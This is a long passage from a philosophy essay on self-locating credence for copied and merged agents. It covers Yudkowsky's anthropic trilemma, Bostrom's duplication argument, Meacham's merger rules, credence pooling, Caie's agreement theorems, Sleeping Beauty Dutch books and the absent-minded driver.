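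A stronger defence of Bostrom's two figures treats the merger as deleting all but one of the copies at random. Each winner then has a one-in-a-trillion chance of surviving, while a loser is sure to survive. A run that is still going at fifteen seconds should multiply its weight for winning, 1,000, by 10^-12 and leave its weight for losing at 1, which gives a credence in winning of exactly one in a billion. Because survival is evidence of having lost, the fall from 99.9% is ordinary conditionalization.

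The problem with this view is that it treats a procedure that destroys no information as almost certain death. Yudkowsky seems to have designed his merger to make that description implausible. The computer compares the programs bit by bit, copies the bits that match, and deletes the whole program if any differ. Changing a single bit in any of the originals would therefore have changed the outcome. The result depends equally on all of them, so none survives at the expense of the others.

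### Giving up on a personal future

Another response is to deny that you will be any particular person in the future. On this view, someone will have your memories in five seconds, and Britney Spears will also exist, but no thread of experience connects you to the first rather than the second. If so, there is no fact about whether *you* will see the winning screen. The hundred-instances story's author came close to this view in a reply to Yudkowsky.

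Yudkowsky finds it hard to believe that no thread of experience connects people to their future selves. If that were true, he thinks, a completely selfish person could jump off a cliff without fear, because someone else would hit the ground. He also doubts that people can choose who counts as their future self. Someone might decide that only lottery winners will count as him, but he would still wake up the next day and see the losing numbers. A commenter suggested that people care about a future person because of a particular kind of causal connection. Natural selection probably fixed which kind matters to them, so they can't change it by deciding to. That explains the fear of cliffs without a thread of experience, but not how to divide the concern among a trillion successors who all have the connection.

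In *Duplication versus probability*, Armstrong uses a simpler case to attack the question of where you will end up. You are carrying an urgent message to your general when you fall into a deep hole. Pulling a lever in the hole will create a duplicate of you outside. You can instead break the lever open and use its wiring as a rope, which gives you a 50% chance of climbing out. If the message is your priority, you should pull the lever, because your duplicate is certain to deliver it. So being both inside and outside the hole is not the same as having a 50% chance of being in each place.

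Armstrong concludes that asking which of the two people you will be is meaningless. You already know everything that will happen, and nothing about it is random. If both people keep their eyes closed after the lever is pulled, they have the same thoughts and evidence, and he considers them the same agent for all practical purposes. He also asks how they should update if the lever makes one copy at first and a million more five seconds later. This is again the problem of copying in stages.

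The lever case shows that an agent can't always treat copying as a gamble when choosing what to do. Only one successor needs to deliver the message, so having one in each place is better than having a single successor with an even chance of being in either. A person with closed eyes may still have a use for a credence. One commenter proposed that every copy should think "I am above" throughout. Half of the copies would be wrong for the first five seconds, but only about one in a million after that, which would fit credences of 1/2 and then almost 1.

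Denying a personal future removes the question "What will I see?", but a run that has woken and not yet looked at the screen can still ask "Have I won?", because that question is about the present. The run's answer still depends on whether the trillion copies count.

### One experience or two

Perhaps a trillion identical runs have no more weight than one. Copying then adds no weight to the winning branch, and your expectation of winning stays at one in a billion. Yudkowsky sees two problems with this rule. In a universe large enough to contain a copy of everything, ordinary observers could no longer outweigh Boltzmann brains by being more numerous. The rule is also easy to get around. The computer could show each of the trillion runs a slightly different scene, so that they count separately, then make them forget the differences before it merges them.

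The issue has a counterpart in the philosophy of mind. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether two brains in exactly the same state have two streams of experience or share one. He calls the first view "Duplication" and the second "Unification". He leaves aside whether there are one or two *persons*, since one person might have two identical experiences at once.

Bostrom defends Duplication mainly by pointing out what Unification would imply. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain to the world, so there would be no moral objection to doing it. The consequences are worse if the universe is infinite. Chance processes would then produce every possible brain state somewhere, and every experience would exist whatever anyone did, so nobody could cause or prevent one.

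Unification would also make it hard to learn from observation. Scientists measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation at about 2.7 K. If that is the true temperature, nearly everyone who measures it gets 2.7 K, and only a few get 3.1 K by mistake. The measurement is evidence because the correct result is so much more common. If each exact experience occurred only once, however many brains had it, the correct result would no longer be more common.

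Bostrom found only one philosopher, Zuboff, who had explicitly defended Unification. Zuboff imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. Surgeons swap small matching parts until all the material has changed places. Zuboff argues that if you are one of the brains, you never move across the table at any point, yet you end up on the other side, so you must have been on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that there are two streams of experience throughout, and it makes no difference whether we say that the brains moved or that they exchanged their material.

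### Partly duplicated circuits

Bostrom uses a thought experiment to ask when one stream of experience becomes two. He assumes that a suitable program would have experiences, and imagines a computer made of copper wires that runs one. You first imagine a plane running lengthwise through every wire, then insert a thin layer of insulation along the plane, and finally pull the two halves apart. This leaves two computers running the same program.

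The second stream must appear when you add the insulation, because imagining a plane changes nothing and moving two halves that are already insulated only changes where they are. Without insulation, if something blocked the upper half of a wire, current would flow around the obstacle through the lower half. The insulation prevents this, so each half would respond to its own inputs and could behave differently from the other, even though the halves carry the same signals with or without insulation.

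You could also add the insulation to one component at a time. If the two signals rejoin after every component, there is still only one stream of experience, because a single logic gate is too simple to have experiences. As the insulated stretches get longer, they eventually become complex enough to produce fragments of experience. Some parts of the experience then occur twice while others occur once.

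Bostrom also considers insulating every component at once with a material that lets signals through at random. He compares this to a computer with unreliable parts, such as a logic gate that gives the right output 99% of the time. By luck, the computer might get through the whole program without a mistake. It has then clearly run the program if its parts are almost perfectly reliable, but has only imitated it if their outputs are pure chance. Bostrom finds it implausible that experience would suddenly disappear at some level of reliability in between, so he suggests that a computer could have a fraction of a stream of experience, such as 0.85. The experience would feel the same, but there would be less of it, just as there is less pain when one person suffers than when two people do.

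This account helps with Yudkowsky's question about someone who runs redundantly on three processors. There is one stream if the processors pool their signals after every operation, but three if each could continue independently with different inputs. A merger could also be gradual, since removing the insulation between two streams little by little would reduce them to one through fractional amounts.

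In *Functionalism and the Number of Minds*, Pruss (2004) argues against standard functionalism, which defines a mind by how its parts function together. Pruss argues that when someone makes an exact copy of a person, the theory implies that there are three minds, or perhaps only one, instead of two. Pruss takes this absurd result as a reason to abandon standard functionalism.

### Why counting experiences does not settle credence

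Even if Bostrom is right that a trillion winning runs have a trillion experiences, one has to add SIA to conclude that a run should be 99.9% confident of having won. Without SIA, one could accept all trillion experiences and still give winning a total credence of one in a billion, divided equally among them. Bostrom's argument about background radiation also needs an extra assumption, which he calls a "methodological postulate", to connect the frequency of an experience to what it is evidence for.

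Unification wouldn't settle the question either. Two servers running in lockstep might share a single experience, but the program would still be running in two places. Whether "I am on server B" is true could matter a great deal if the servers were about to receive different messages. The same problem arises in the lottery even for a program with no experiences.

The value of identical copies is a separate question. A commenter on *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* considers people who prefer a plan that guarantees at least one copy survives. They might partly believe in Unification, or they might think that two identical streams of experience are not twice as valuable as one. Someone with the second view could agree with Bostrom about the number of streams and accept SIA for credence.

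### Choosing a policy instead

Wei Dai, who had been thinking about copying and probability since 1997, eventually decided that agents who can copy and merge themselves should make decisions without self-locating probabilities. Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 1*, gives an example in which a mad scientist has uploaded you to a computer and rolls a fair ten-sided die. If it lands on 0, he makes 90 duplicates of you. You then guess whether it landed on 0, and if you are right he will support your family. The copies are identical, so they all give the same answer.

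Across the ten equally likely outcomes, there are 91 copies of you where the die landed on 0 and nine where it didn't. If every copy counts equally, you should be 91% confident that it landed on 0. Dai would still answer "no", because that supports his family in nine of the ten outcomes, and the number of copies makes no difference to the family.

Hal Finney, another member of the mailing list, pointed out that if the 91 copies had hours or days to grow apart, the thought that you were probably one of them would be compelling, but you would still want to answer "no" for the sake of your family. He concluded that the example might not show anything wrong with the probability. Dai replied that there was no reason to calculate a probability he would end up ignoring.

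Finney's point seems right, because the 91% credence can lead to the same choice if each copy considers how much its answer contributes. When the die lands on 0, 91 copies jointly secure one payment, so each can claim 1/91 of it. The expected share is 0.91 × 1/91, or 0.01 of a payment, for answering "yes" and 0.09 × 1, or 0.09, for answering "no". "No" is therefore nine times better, as Dai says. Another member, Stathis Papaioannou, noted that the problem would change if the family were duplicated too, or if you wanted the reward for yourself. As with Adlam's bets, the choice depends on values as well as credences, so the example doesn't show that the credence is useless.

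Dai later proposed updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent chooses the policy it would have judged best from the start, without revising its probabilities when it makes observations. In the lottery trick, the ticket wins with the same probability whether or not the computer makes any copies, so a UDT agent would find the copies worth making only if it values a trillion runs enjoying the news for ten seconds.

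The drawback of UDT, as Dai acknowledged in the comments on *The Anthropic Trilemma*, is that many human preferences are about what people expect to experience. Suppose someone is going to torture you in an hour. Should you spend the hour making as many copies of yourself as possible, none of whom will be tortured, so that you can expect to be one of them? To answer this using UDT, you first have to decide how much you care about each copy. Yudkowsky objected that he can't use the theory to work out what he will see next, which is something he cares about. About 12 years later, Dai said he was not aware of any significant progress on the puzzle and had mostly stopped working on it.

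### A population of learning robots

Vanessa Kosoy's proposal keeps the probabilities but doesn't require the same set to hold at every time. She imagines a population of robots that learn from rewards, in an environment that can copy them or delete parts of their memories. For example, if the environment makes ten copies of a robot every time the robot sees a red light, a robot picked at random will remember far more red lights than the physical frequency would suggest.

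A simple version has two states, 0 and 1. At each step, a robot in state 0 moves to state 1, and a robot in state 1 becomes two robots, one in each state. The example starts with one robot in state 0. After two steps there are two robots, one with the history 0-1-0 and one with 0-1-1. After three steps there are three robots, two of which have histories that begin 0-1-1. The proportion of robots that remember that beginning has risen from 1/2 to 2/3, although the past hasn't changed.

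In this example the proportions eventually settle, and a robot could learn them. That may not happen when the robots can choose their actions. Suppose a fair coin sends each robot to state 0 or state 1, and the robots then choose whether to double everyone in state 0 or everyone in state 1. If they always double those in state 0, two-thirds of the resulting robots will remember being sent to state 0. If they always double those in state 1, only one-third will. The coin's apparent bias depends on what the robots do after the toss, much as copying the winners makes the lottery look easy to win.

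Kosoy's solution uses infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents that can't describe their environment with one probability distribution. The agent considers a set of distributions and chooses the policy that does best in the worst case, as if an adversary called Murphy were choosing the distribution. In the robots' case, Murphy picks a moment and guesses which policy the robots have followed up to then. A simulation computes the population that this policy would produce and selects one robot from it at random. The agent then receives that robot's observations, one after another. If the agent ever does something that Murphy didn't predict, it gets the maximum reward, so Murphy has an incentive to guess correctly.

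The result is a single hypothesis that fits what an average robot sees at any moment. The average can weight some robots more than others, as long as the weighting method is fixed. An agent can therefore learn and act without deciding how much each copy counts. In the lottery, the set would include both the moment when most runs are winners and the later moment when most are losers. This approach lets the agent choose a policy, but doesn't determine how confident a newly woken run should be that it has won. Kosoy's worked model also leaves out memory deletion, and she had not verified that its guaranteed performance is as good as the best average the population could achieve.

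### A weight that copies share

Yudkowsky noticed that quantum mechanics avoids the puzzle. Suppose the winning branch, with its weight of one in a billion, splits into a trillion smaller branches inside a quantum computer. Their total weight is still one in a billion, and it stays the same if they merge again. He could not see how similar rules would apply to ordinary computers, where the number of processors can go up or down and an operator can move processors from one mind to another.

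A credence doesn't have to correspond to a physical quantity, however. Schwarz's rule for splits already conserves weight, because it divides the credence in each centre among that centre's successors. In the lottery, it gives each of the trillion winning runs a credence of 10^-21. At the merger, these runs all have the same successor, which receives the sum of their credences, 10^-9. A run that hasn't looked at the screen therefore has a credence of one in a billion that it won, both before and after the merger.

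All three claims of linear centred probability hold under this rule. Credences over centres add, and the winning runs get equal weight. The merged run's credence is an average of its predecessors' credences, which are all the same, so the weights in the average don't matter.

The claims lead to a contradiction only when combined with SIA. At five seconds, each run that hasn't looked at the screen is then 99.9% confident that it has won. Any weighted average of these identical figures is also 99.9%, so the merged run should be just as confident. But applying SIA again at fifteen seconds gives a one in a billion probability of having won. Avoiding the contradiction therefore requires either giving up the averaging claim, perhaps by treating the merger as a deletion, or rejecting SIA's rule that a possibility gains weight when its runs multiply.

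The lottery is therefore a strong objection to combining SIA with averaging, but only a weak one to linear centred probability alone. Dividing a fixed weight among the copies still leads to the problem that halfers face with the nearly certain coin. If the copies have serial numbers and a lone loser would be number 1, a run that learns it is number 1 must lower its credence in winning from one in a billion to about one in a billion trillion. Averaging is also easiest to defend for exact copies, which have no differences of opinion to combine, and harder to defend when the runs have learned different things before they merge.

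## Copies merged after learning different things

Suppose the operator starts identical runs on servers A and B, lets them work separately for an hour, and then merges them into a single run on server C. Just before the merge, each run has read documents the other hasn't. The run on A is 3/4 confident that a certain file is corrupt, while the run on B is 1/4 confident. How confident should the merged run be?

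Conditionalization alone can't determine the merged run's credences, because it calculates new credences from one set of old credences, and the merged run has two. The third claim of linear centred probability is that the merged run should use a weighted average. Whether that works depends on which credences are averaged and how much of the evidence behind them the merged run still has.

### Meacham's rule for mergers

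Meacham proposes working out what conditionalization would prescribe to each predecessor, given the merged agent's new evidence, and then requiring the merged agent's credences to be some mixture of the results. With two predecessors, whose old credences are P_1 and P_2, and new evidence E, the rule is:

P_merged(X) = w_1 × P_1(X given E) + w_2 × P_2(X given E)

The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. In Meacham's example, conditionalization prescribes a credence of 1/3 to one predecessor and 1/2 to the other, so the merged agent may have any credence from 1/3 to 1/2.

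The same weights have to apply to every claim. Suppose the predecessors' credences in rain are 1/3 and 1/2, so their credences in no rain are 2/3 and 1/2. If the merged agent took its credence in rain from the first and its credence in no rain from the second, the two would add up to 5/6 instead of 1. Using a single set of weights prevents this, because a weighted average of probability functions is itself a probability function.

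Meacham considers a plain average the other natural proposal, but he leaves the weights open for two reasons. First, a fixed average is harder to combine with his extension to merged agents that don't know what their predecessors believed. His extension has such an agent mix the prescriptions for all the predecessors it might have had. He doesn't think this technical difficulty is fatal. Second, averaging conflicts with a principle he proposes for all rules of belief change.

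### The Learning Principle

Meacham's Learning Principle, like Schwarz's condition of dynamic stability, is meant to rule out changes of belief that will happen whatever the evidence is. It requires an agent's current credence in any uncentred claim to lie within the range of credences that the agent's updating rule prescribes to its possible successors. Credences about the time are exempt. For agents who might die, Meacham adds a stand-in for the missing successor, which is certain that the actual world is the one where the death occurs. Without the stand-in, a prisoner who has credence 1/2 in surviving a coin toss, and who will be certain of the result if still alive, would violate the principle.

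The thirder's answer to the coin-and-copy case breaks the principle, because every successor's credence in heads falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The double-halfer update that Meacham defended in an earlier paper also breaks it, because it can make an agent more confident that it was copied, no matter which server it finds itself on. Meacham's later rule for splits satisfies the principle.

Mergers seem to make the principle impossible to satisfy. Suppose two agents with credences of 1/3 and 1/2 know that they are about to merge and that they will receive no relevant news. A rule that requires the merged agent to have a credence of 1/2 violates the principle for the agent at 1/3, a rule that requires 1/3 violates it for the agent at 1/2, and a rule that requires the average, 5/12, violates it for both. Meacham's solution is a rule that permits any credence from 1/3 to 1/2, because that range includes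 both agents' original credences.

The range satisfies the letter of the principle, but the merged agent will still end up with some particular credence. If both agents can predict that it will be 5/12, each expects a change in credence that no evidence explains. There is a better solution when the predecessors disagree because they have seen different things, since merging then gives each of them new evidence.

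### Two runs and two signals

Suppose both runs start with credence 1/2 that the file is corrupt, and each then reads the result of a different test. Each test comes back positive with probability 3/4 if the file is corrupt and 1/4 if it is intact, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 3 to 1 in favour of corruption. The two results are independent given whether the file is corrupt. Both tests come back positive, so each run raises its credence that the file is corrupt to 3/4.

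If two runs start from even odds and each gets a positive result that multiplies the odds by 3, each reaches a credence of 3/4. Averaging their credences also gives 3/4. But the merged run has both results, so it should reach odds of 9 to 1, or a credence of 9/10. With ten runs and ten positive results, the odds would be 59,049 to 1, while the average would still be 3/4.

Meacham's rule also gives 9/10 if the merged run's evidence includes both records. The run on A had credence 3/4 before seeing B's result, and conditionalizing on that result raises it to 9/10. The run on B likewise reaches 9/10 by conditionalizing on A's result. Mixing these two credences gives 9/10 whatever the weights. The averaging mistake is to mix the credences the runs had *before* they saw each other's evidence.

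The merged credence is also consistent with the Learning Principle. Before the merger, the run on A assigns probability 5/8 to B's result being positive, which would make the merged credence 9/10, and 3/8 to its being negative, which would make it 1/2. The expected merged credence is therefore 3/4, the same as the run's present credence. If the merged run averaged the two credences instead, the result would be 3/4 after a positive result and 1/2 after a negative one, so the run on A could expect its credence to fall or stay the same, but never to rise.

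If both runs read the same test result, the merged run should instead stay at 3/4. B's record was certain to match A's, so it adds no evidence, and a credence of 9/10 would count one test twice. The merged run therefore needs to know where its records came from as well as what they contain. If, before comparing the records, it thinks there is an even chance that they describe the same test, its credence after finding that they match should be 21/26, or about 0.81. This is slightly below the midpoint of 0.75 and 0.9 because matching results are evidence of a single test.

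### Averaging, geometric pooling and multiplication

When only the credences survive the merger, there are several ways to combine them, and Pettigrew (2022) defines two standard ones in *Aggregating agents with opinions about different propositions*. Linear pooling takes the arithmetic mean of the credences in each claim. Geometric pooling takes the geometric mean of the credences in each possible state of the world, then rescales the results to sum to 1. For two runs and a yes-or-no question, the geometrically pooled odds are the square root of the product of the runs' odds. If both runs have a credence of 3/4, both methods give 3/4.

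To reach 9/10 one has to multiply the odds and leave out the square root. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, recommend a multiplicative rule, which they call Upco, for someone who learns another person's credence. If the two credences are p and q, both people should move to:

pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

"Updating on the Credences of Others" uses the term "synergy" for cases where two opinions support each other and the result is more extreme than either. Averaging can never produce this. The paper says that agents should conditionalize on the other person's credence if they can, and it offers Upco as a shortcut for those who can't do the full calculation.

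Upco multiplies the two runs' odds, so it counts the prior they inherited from the original twice. This is harmless when the prior is 1/2, because the prior odds are then 1. But suppose the original was only 1/10 confident that the file was corrupt. One positive result raises each run's credence to 1/4, and the two results together should raise the merged run's credence to 1/2, but Upco gives 1/10. Easwaran and colleagues say their rule can be modified for people who share background knowledge. For two copies with independent evidence, the correction is to multiply their odds and then divide by the prior odds.

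| Case | Run A | Run B | Linear | Geometric | Upco | All the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior 1/2, two positive tests | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Prior 1/2, both read the same test | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Prior 1/2, A's evidence 3 to 1 for, B's 9 to 1 against | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Prior 1/10, two positive tests | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

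The first two rows have identical credences but different right answers, so no formula that uses only the final credences can give the right answer in both.

Another weakness of linear pooling is that the result can depend on when the merger happens. If the two runs, with credences of 3/4 and 1/4 in corruption, merge by plain averaging and the merged run then reads a positive test, its credence rises from 1/2 to 3/4. If both runs read the test just before they merge, their credences rise to 9/10 and 1/2, which average to 7/10. Geometric pooling gives 3/4 in either order. So does Meacham's rule, as long as the weights can change. The run that was more confident of corruption gave the positive result a higher probability, and if its weight rises in proportion, from 1/2 to 5/8, the weighted average is 3/4. This is a further reason to prefer Meacham's open weights to a fixed average.

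Easwaran and colleagues also object that averaging almost never preserves judgments of independence. Suppose runs A and B both consider two claims independent. A is 0.8 confident in each claim and B is 0.2 confident in each, so their credences that both claims are true are 0.64 and 0.04. After averaging, the merged run is 0.5 confident in each claim and 0.34 confident in both, instead of the 0.25 that independence requires. Learning that one claim is true would raise the merged run's confidence in the other to 0.68, although it would not have changed A's or B's.

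Runs that have worked on different things may also have opinions about different questions, which is the problem Pettigrew's paper addresses. In one of his examples, exactly one of X, Y and Z is true. One individual has credences of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 in them, and another has credences of 0.2 in X and 0.6 in Y and has not considered Z. Averaging the available credences gives 0.15, 0.5 and 0.5, which add up to more than 1. Pettigrew argues that a credence an individual is committed to should count as if the individual held it explicitly. The second individual is committed to 0.2 for Z, so the average for Z becomes 0.35.

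### Moving beliefs to the merged location

The runs' beliefs about themselves need different treatment. At the end of the hour, the runs on A and B are each certain of their own location, but the merged run is on C. Averaging their credences would leave the merged run divided equally between A and B, both of which are wrong. Geometric pooling would give no answer, because Pettigrew's definition requires at least one possibility to which everyone gives some credence.

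The shift described earlier for agents who lose track of the day also works here. The merged run starts from what each predecessor believed about its *successor*. If both knew the operator's plan, both were certain that their successor would be on C, so any mixture of their beliefs makes the merged run certain that it is on C. Meacham doesn't work through this example, but the result follows from his rules if the shift comes before the mixing.

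The shift also settles questions about the merged run's past. If "I was on A" means that at least one of its predecessors was on A, it is true, and so is "I was on B". If each claim instead means that all the predecessors were on the named server, both are false. The merged run should not give each claim a credence of 1/2 on either reading, even if its predecessors never learned which server they were on, because they were two centres in one world and have become one.

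A run's location can also be evidence about the world. Suppose the operator copied the agent only because a fair coin landed tails, and both runs have since learned which server they are on. Under Schwarz's rule for splits, the run on A is 2/3 confident of heads and the run on B is certain of tails. Averaging these credences makes the merged run 1/3 confident of heads. But the merger could not have happened if the coin had landed heads, so a run that knows it is the product of a merger should be certain of tails. Meacham's rule gives this result because it conditions each predecessor's credences on the new evidence before mixing them.

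### Disagreement that sharing does not remove

The signal example suggests that copies should always agree once they have shared everything. Robert Aumann proved something close to this for ordinary beliefs about the world in 1976. He showed that people who conditionalize the same prior must have the same credence in a claim if their credences in it, and certain facts about how they reason, are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. A related theorem says that these people must agree about everything if exactly what each of them knows is common knowledge.

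Caie, in *Agreement Theorems for Self-Locating Belief*, shows that both theorems fail for agents with self-locating beliefs, even when the disagreement is about an uncentred claim. His first example has two agents and two possible worlds. In terms of the servers, the runs on A and B each know which server they are on but not whether the file is corrupt, and they share this prior:

| | I am the run on A | I am the run on B |
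|---|---|---|
| The file is corrupt | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| The file is intact | 3/8 | 1/8 |

The run on A conditionalizes on being on A and becomes 1/4 confident that the file is corrupt, while the run on B becomes 3/4 confident. Each knows what the other knows and believes, so they have nothing left to tell each other. The run on A can learn that the other run is on B, but it can't adopt the other run's evidence, "*I* am on B".

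The prior in this example violates the principle of indifference between copies, since it gives B three times A's probability in one world and a third of A's probability in the other. Caie proves that the agents will again agree about the world if the prior gives equal probability to all the centres in each world and everyone whom any of the agents might have been takes part in the sharing. This gives copies another reason to start with equal weights. With unequal weights, they can disagree about ordinary facts solely because of which copy each one is.

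Equal weights don't guarantee agreement when some of the possible selves are absent. Caie's *Agreement and Updating For Self-Locating Belief* gives an example that varies the coin-and-copy case. Esme wakes with her eyes closed. If a fair coin landed tails, a duplicate of her wakes in another room. Esme then opens her eyes, sees a red room and knows she is Esme. Adam is awake in a third room throughout. He and Esme can predict each other's states of mind perfectly, and neither learns how the coin landed.

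Adam's credence in heads should stay at 1/2 throughout. Esme's credences follow the same pattern as in the Sleeping Beauty problem. The thirder view therefore implies that she disagrees with Adam while her eyes are closed, and the Lewisian halfer view implies that she disagrees with him once her eyes are open. Adam and Esme agree at both times only on the double halfer view.

Caie finds it very plausible that some rational way of updating would guarantee that people who have pooled all they know agree about the world. He shows that some prior always achieves this, although it may have to favour some centres over others. He therefore counts these disagreements against both the thirder and the Lewisian halfer.

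Thirders can reply that while Esme's eyes are closed, she knows that Adam knows what *Esme* believes, but she can't be sure that he knows what *she* believes, since she might be the duplicate. One could require that each person know, in the first person, that the others know her state of mind. Caie proves that equal weights do guarantee agreement under this stricter requirement. This helps the thirder, whose disagreement with Adam ends when Esme opens her eyes, but not the Lewisian halfer, whose disagreement begins then. Caie rejects the requirement as a general account of pooled information because it would imply that two people in conversation sometimes can't pass on their evidence about the world when one of them is unsure who she is.

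### Merging two runs that still disagree

A merger avoids that dispute because the merged run knows which two runs went into it. Suppose an operator recreates Esme's case in software, with a monitoring run in Adam's role and a working run in Esme's, both started from the same file. If a fair coin lands tails, the operator copies the working run, and neither of the two resulting working runs knows which copy it is. The operator then merges the monitoring run with the working run, or with one of the two chosen at random if it was copied.

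On the thirder's view, the working run assigns credence 1/3 to heads and 1/3 to being each of the two copies on tails. It was certain to take part in the merger on heads and had an even chance on tails. When it finds itself merged, it multiplies its credences by these chances to get 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6, which normalize to a credence of 1/2 in heads. The monitor's credence is also 1/2, so the mixture rule gives 1/2 however it weights the two.

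On the Lewisian view, the working run starts with credences of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The merger leaves 1/2, 1/8 and 1/8, which renormalize to give the working run a credence of 2/3 in heads, while the monitor's is still 1/2. Meacham's rule for mergers then allows the merged run any credence in heads from 1/2 to 2/3, although its predecessors came from the same file and it has all the evidence of both. Meacham's rule for splits gives the Lewisian figures, so his theory itself allows this range. The obvious answer is 1/2, since the coin was fair and a merger was certain. A defender of the Lewisian view has to explain why the working run's credence should move the merged run's away from 1/2.

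### When a weighted average is right

Apart from such cases, two copies that started with the same credences and updated correctly can disagree only because they received different evidence. If the merged run has all the records and information about which are independent, both predecessors have the same credences conditional on those records. The weighted-average claim is then true but trivial, because the values being averaged are equal.

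Averaging matters when the merged run can't recover the evidence, but whether a plain average is accurate is then a matter of luck. The average is right if the two runs read the same test and badly wrong if they read independent tests. A merged run that remembers the credences, the shared prior and the fact that the tests were independent can still calculate the likelihood ratios and reach 9/10.

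A weighted average of the final credences is exactly right in one kind of case, where the merged run knows that one of the two logs is genuine and the other is meaningless noise. If it examines both and is 70% confident that A's log is the genuine one, it should give A's credence a weight of 0.7 and B's a weight of 0.3. These weights are the run's credences about which log to trust, and the average follows from the laws of probability.

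The weights have no such basis when the runs would still disagree after seeing all the same evidence, for instance because the operator retrained one of them during the hour. Conditionalization then gives two different answers, and the laws of probability don't determine which to use. Meacham's range fits this case best, because it keeps the merged run's credence between those of its predecessors and lets the weights depend on whatever is known about which predecessor is the better judge.

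## Copies that must bet and act

Runs that never merge still have to make decisions, and an operator might offer them bets to learn what they believe. Suppose a fair coin determined whether there is one run (heads) or two (tails), and every run can buy a coupon that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, uses a coupon like this in the Sleeping Beauty problem and finds that the highest price an agent will pay depends on much more than its credence in tails.

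It depends, for a start, on whose winnings count. If all the runs share one account, a policy of buying at price x gains 2(1 − x) on tails, because two runs buy, and loses x on heads. Its expected value is:

1/2 × 2(1 − x) − 1/2 × x = 1 − 3x/2

The runs should therefore buy at any price below $2/3. If the average winnings per run matter instead, the value of buying at price x is 1/2 × (1 − x) − 1/2 × x, or 1/2 − x, so the runs should buy only below $1/2. Neither calculation uses the probability of being a particular run.

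The price also depends on how a run treats its twin's choice. Under causal decision theory, an agent counts only what its own act causes, here the purchase of one coupon. Under evidential decision theory, it counts whatever the act indicates. Since identical runs decide alike, buying a coupon indicates that any twin is buying one too. The table shows the highest price a run will pay if it reasons from its own credence and wants to increase the shared account.

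| | Causal: one coupon on tails | Evidential: two coupons on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Halfer (credence 1/2 in tails) | $0.50 | $0.67 |
| Thirder (credence 2/3 in tails) | $0.67 | $0.80 |

A causal thirder and an evidential halfer both pay up to $0.67, the best limit for the account, so an observer can't tell them apart by what they pay. If each run keeps its own winnings and cares about nothing else, its twin's purchase no longer matters, and the most it will pay equals its credence under either decision theory. But the observer would have to know the run's goals before inferring its credence from the price.

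### Sure losses for halfers and thirders

An agent with either of the other two combinations can accept bets that together guarantee a loss. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) credits Hitchcock with a Dutch book against halfers who use causal decision theory, and Briggs with one against thirders who use evidential decision theory. The table gives a simple version of each, with illustrative figures. In both, Beauty accepts one bet on Sunday and another every time she wakes.

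| | Bet on Sunday | Bet at each waking | Total on heads | Total on tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal halfer | wins $10 on tails, loses $9 on heads | wins $8 on heads, loses $7 on tails | −$1 | −$4 |
| Evidential thirder | wins $8 on heads, loses $7 on tails | wins $3 on tails, loses $9 on heads | −$1 | −$1 |

The first row uses the same bets that cost Fred's successors money. A causal halfer accepts the waking bet because she counts only one of the two losses on tails. An evidential halfer would count both and refuse the bet.

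The evidential thirder makes the opposite mistake. She values the waking bet at 2/3 × 2 × $3 − 1/3 × $9 = $1. She counts the second waking twice, once when she raises her credence in tails to 2/3 and again when she doubles her winnings. A causal thirder doesn't double the winnings, so she values the bet at −$1 and refuses it.

Each book therefore counts only against a combination of a credence and a decision theory, not against a credence alone. The 2017 paper still argues that thirding has an advantage. It notes that an evidential agent's choice is also evidence about what she does in other, similar situations, which makes the effects of the choice hard to count correctly. But its argument covers "additive" games, in which the winnings from separate wakings add up, and it acknowledges that a different natural class of games might favour halfing.

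Armstrong objects that these arguments depend on an assumption about how much the copies value one another. Beauty bets with the same money each time she wakes, but two runs of an agent working for different owners may not. Dutch books fail to decide between SIA and SSA, which he considers one of the strongest arguments against using ordinary probability in such cases.

### The absent-minded driver

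The problem changes when the agent's own choices, rather than a coin, determine how many times it chooses. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a driver in a bar planning his route home. The first exit on the highway leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (payoff 4), and if he passes both, he will have to spend the night at a motel (payoff 1). He knows that when he reaches an exit, he won't be able to tell which one it is or remember whether he has already passed one.

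An operator could recreate this problem by starting a run from a saved file and letting it choose "exit" or "continue". The operator starts a second run from the same file, with the same choice, only if the first run continues. Neither run has information showing whether it is the first.

If the driver can't randomise, he can't get home. Always exiting pays 0, and always continuing pays 1. Suppose instead that he continues with probability p at each intersection. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so the plan is worth:

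V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The slope, 4 − 6p, is zero when p is 2/3, so the best plan is to continue with probability 2/3 at each intersection. This plan is worth 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3. Tossing a fair coin instead would be worth 1.25.

Now suppose that the driver reaches an intersection. Under this plan, he reaches the first intersection on every trip and the second on two trips out of three. Counting visits, as a thirder counts wakings, gives him a credence of 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5 that he is at the first. If he reasons causally, he considers only his present choice and assumes that he will follow the plan at any other intersection:

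- Exiting is worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5.
- Continuing is worth 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5.

The two options are equally good, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that every best plan passes this test when the agent sets his credences by counting visits.

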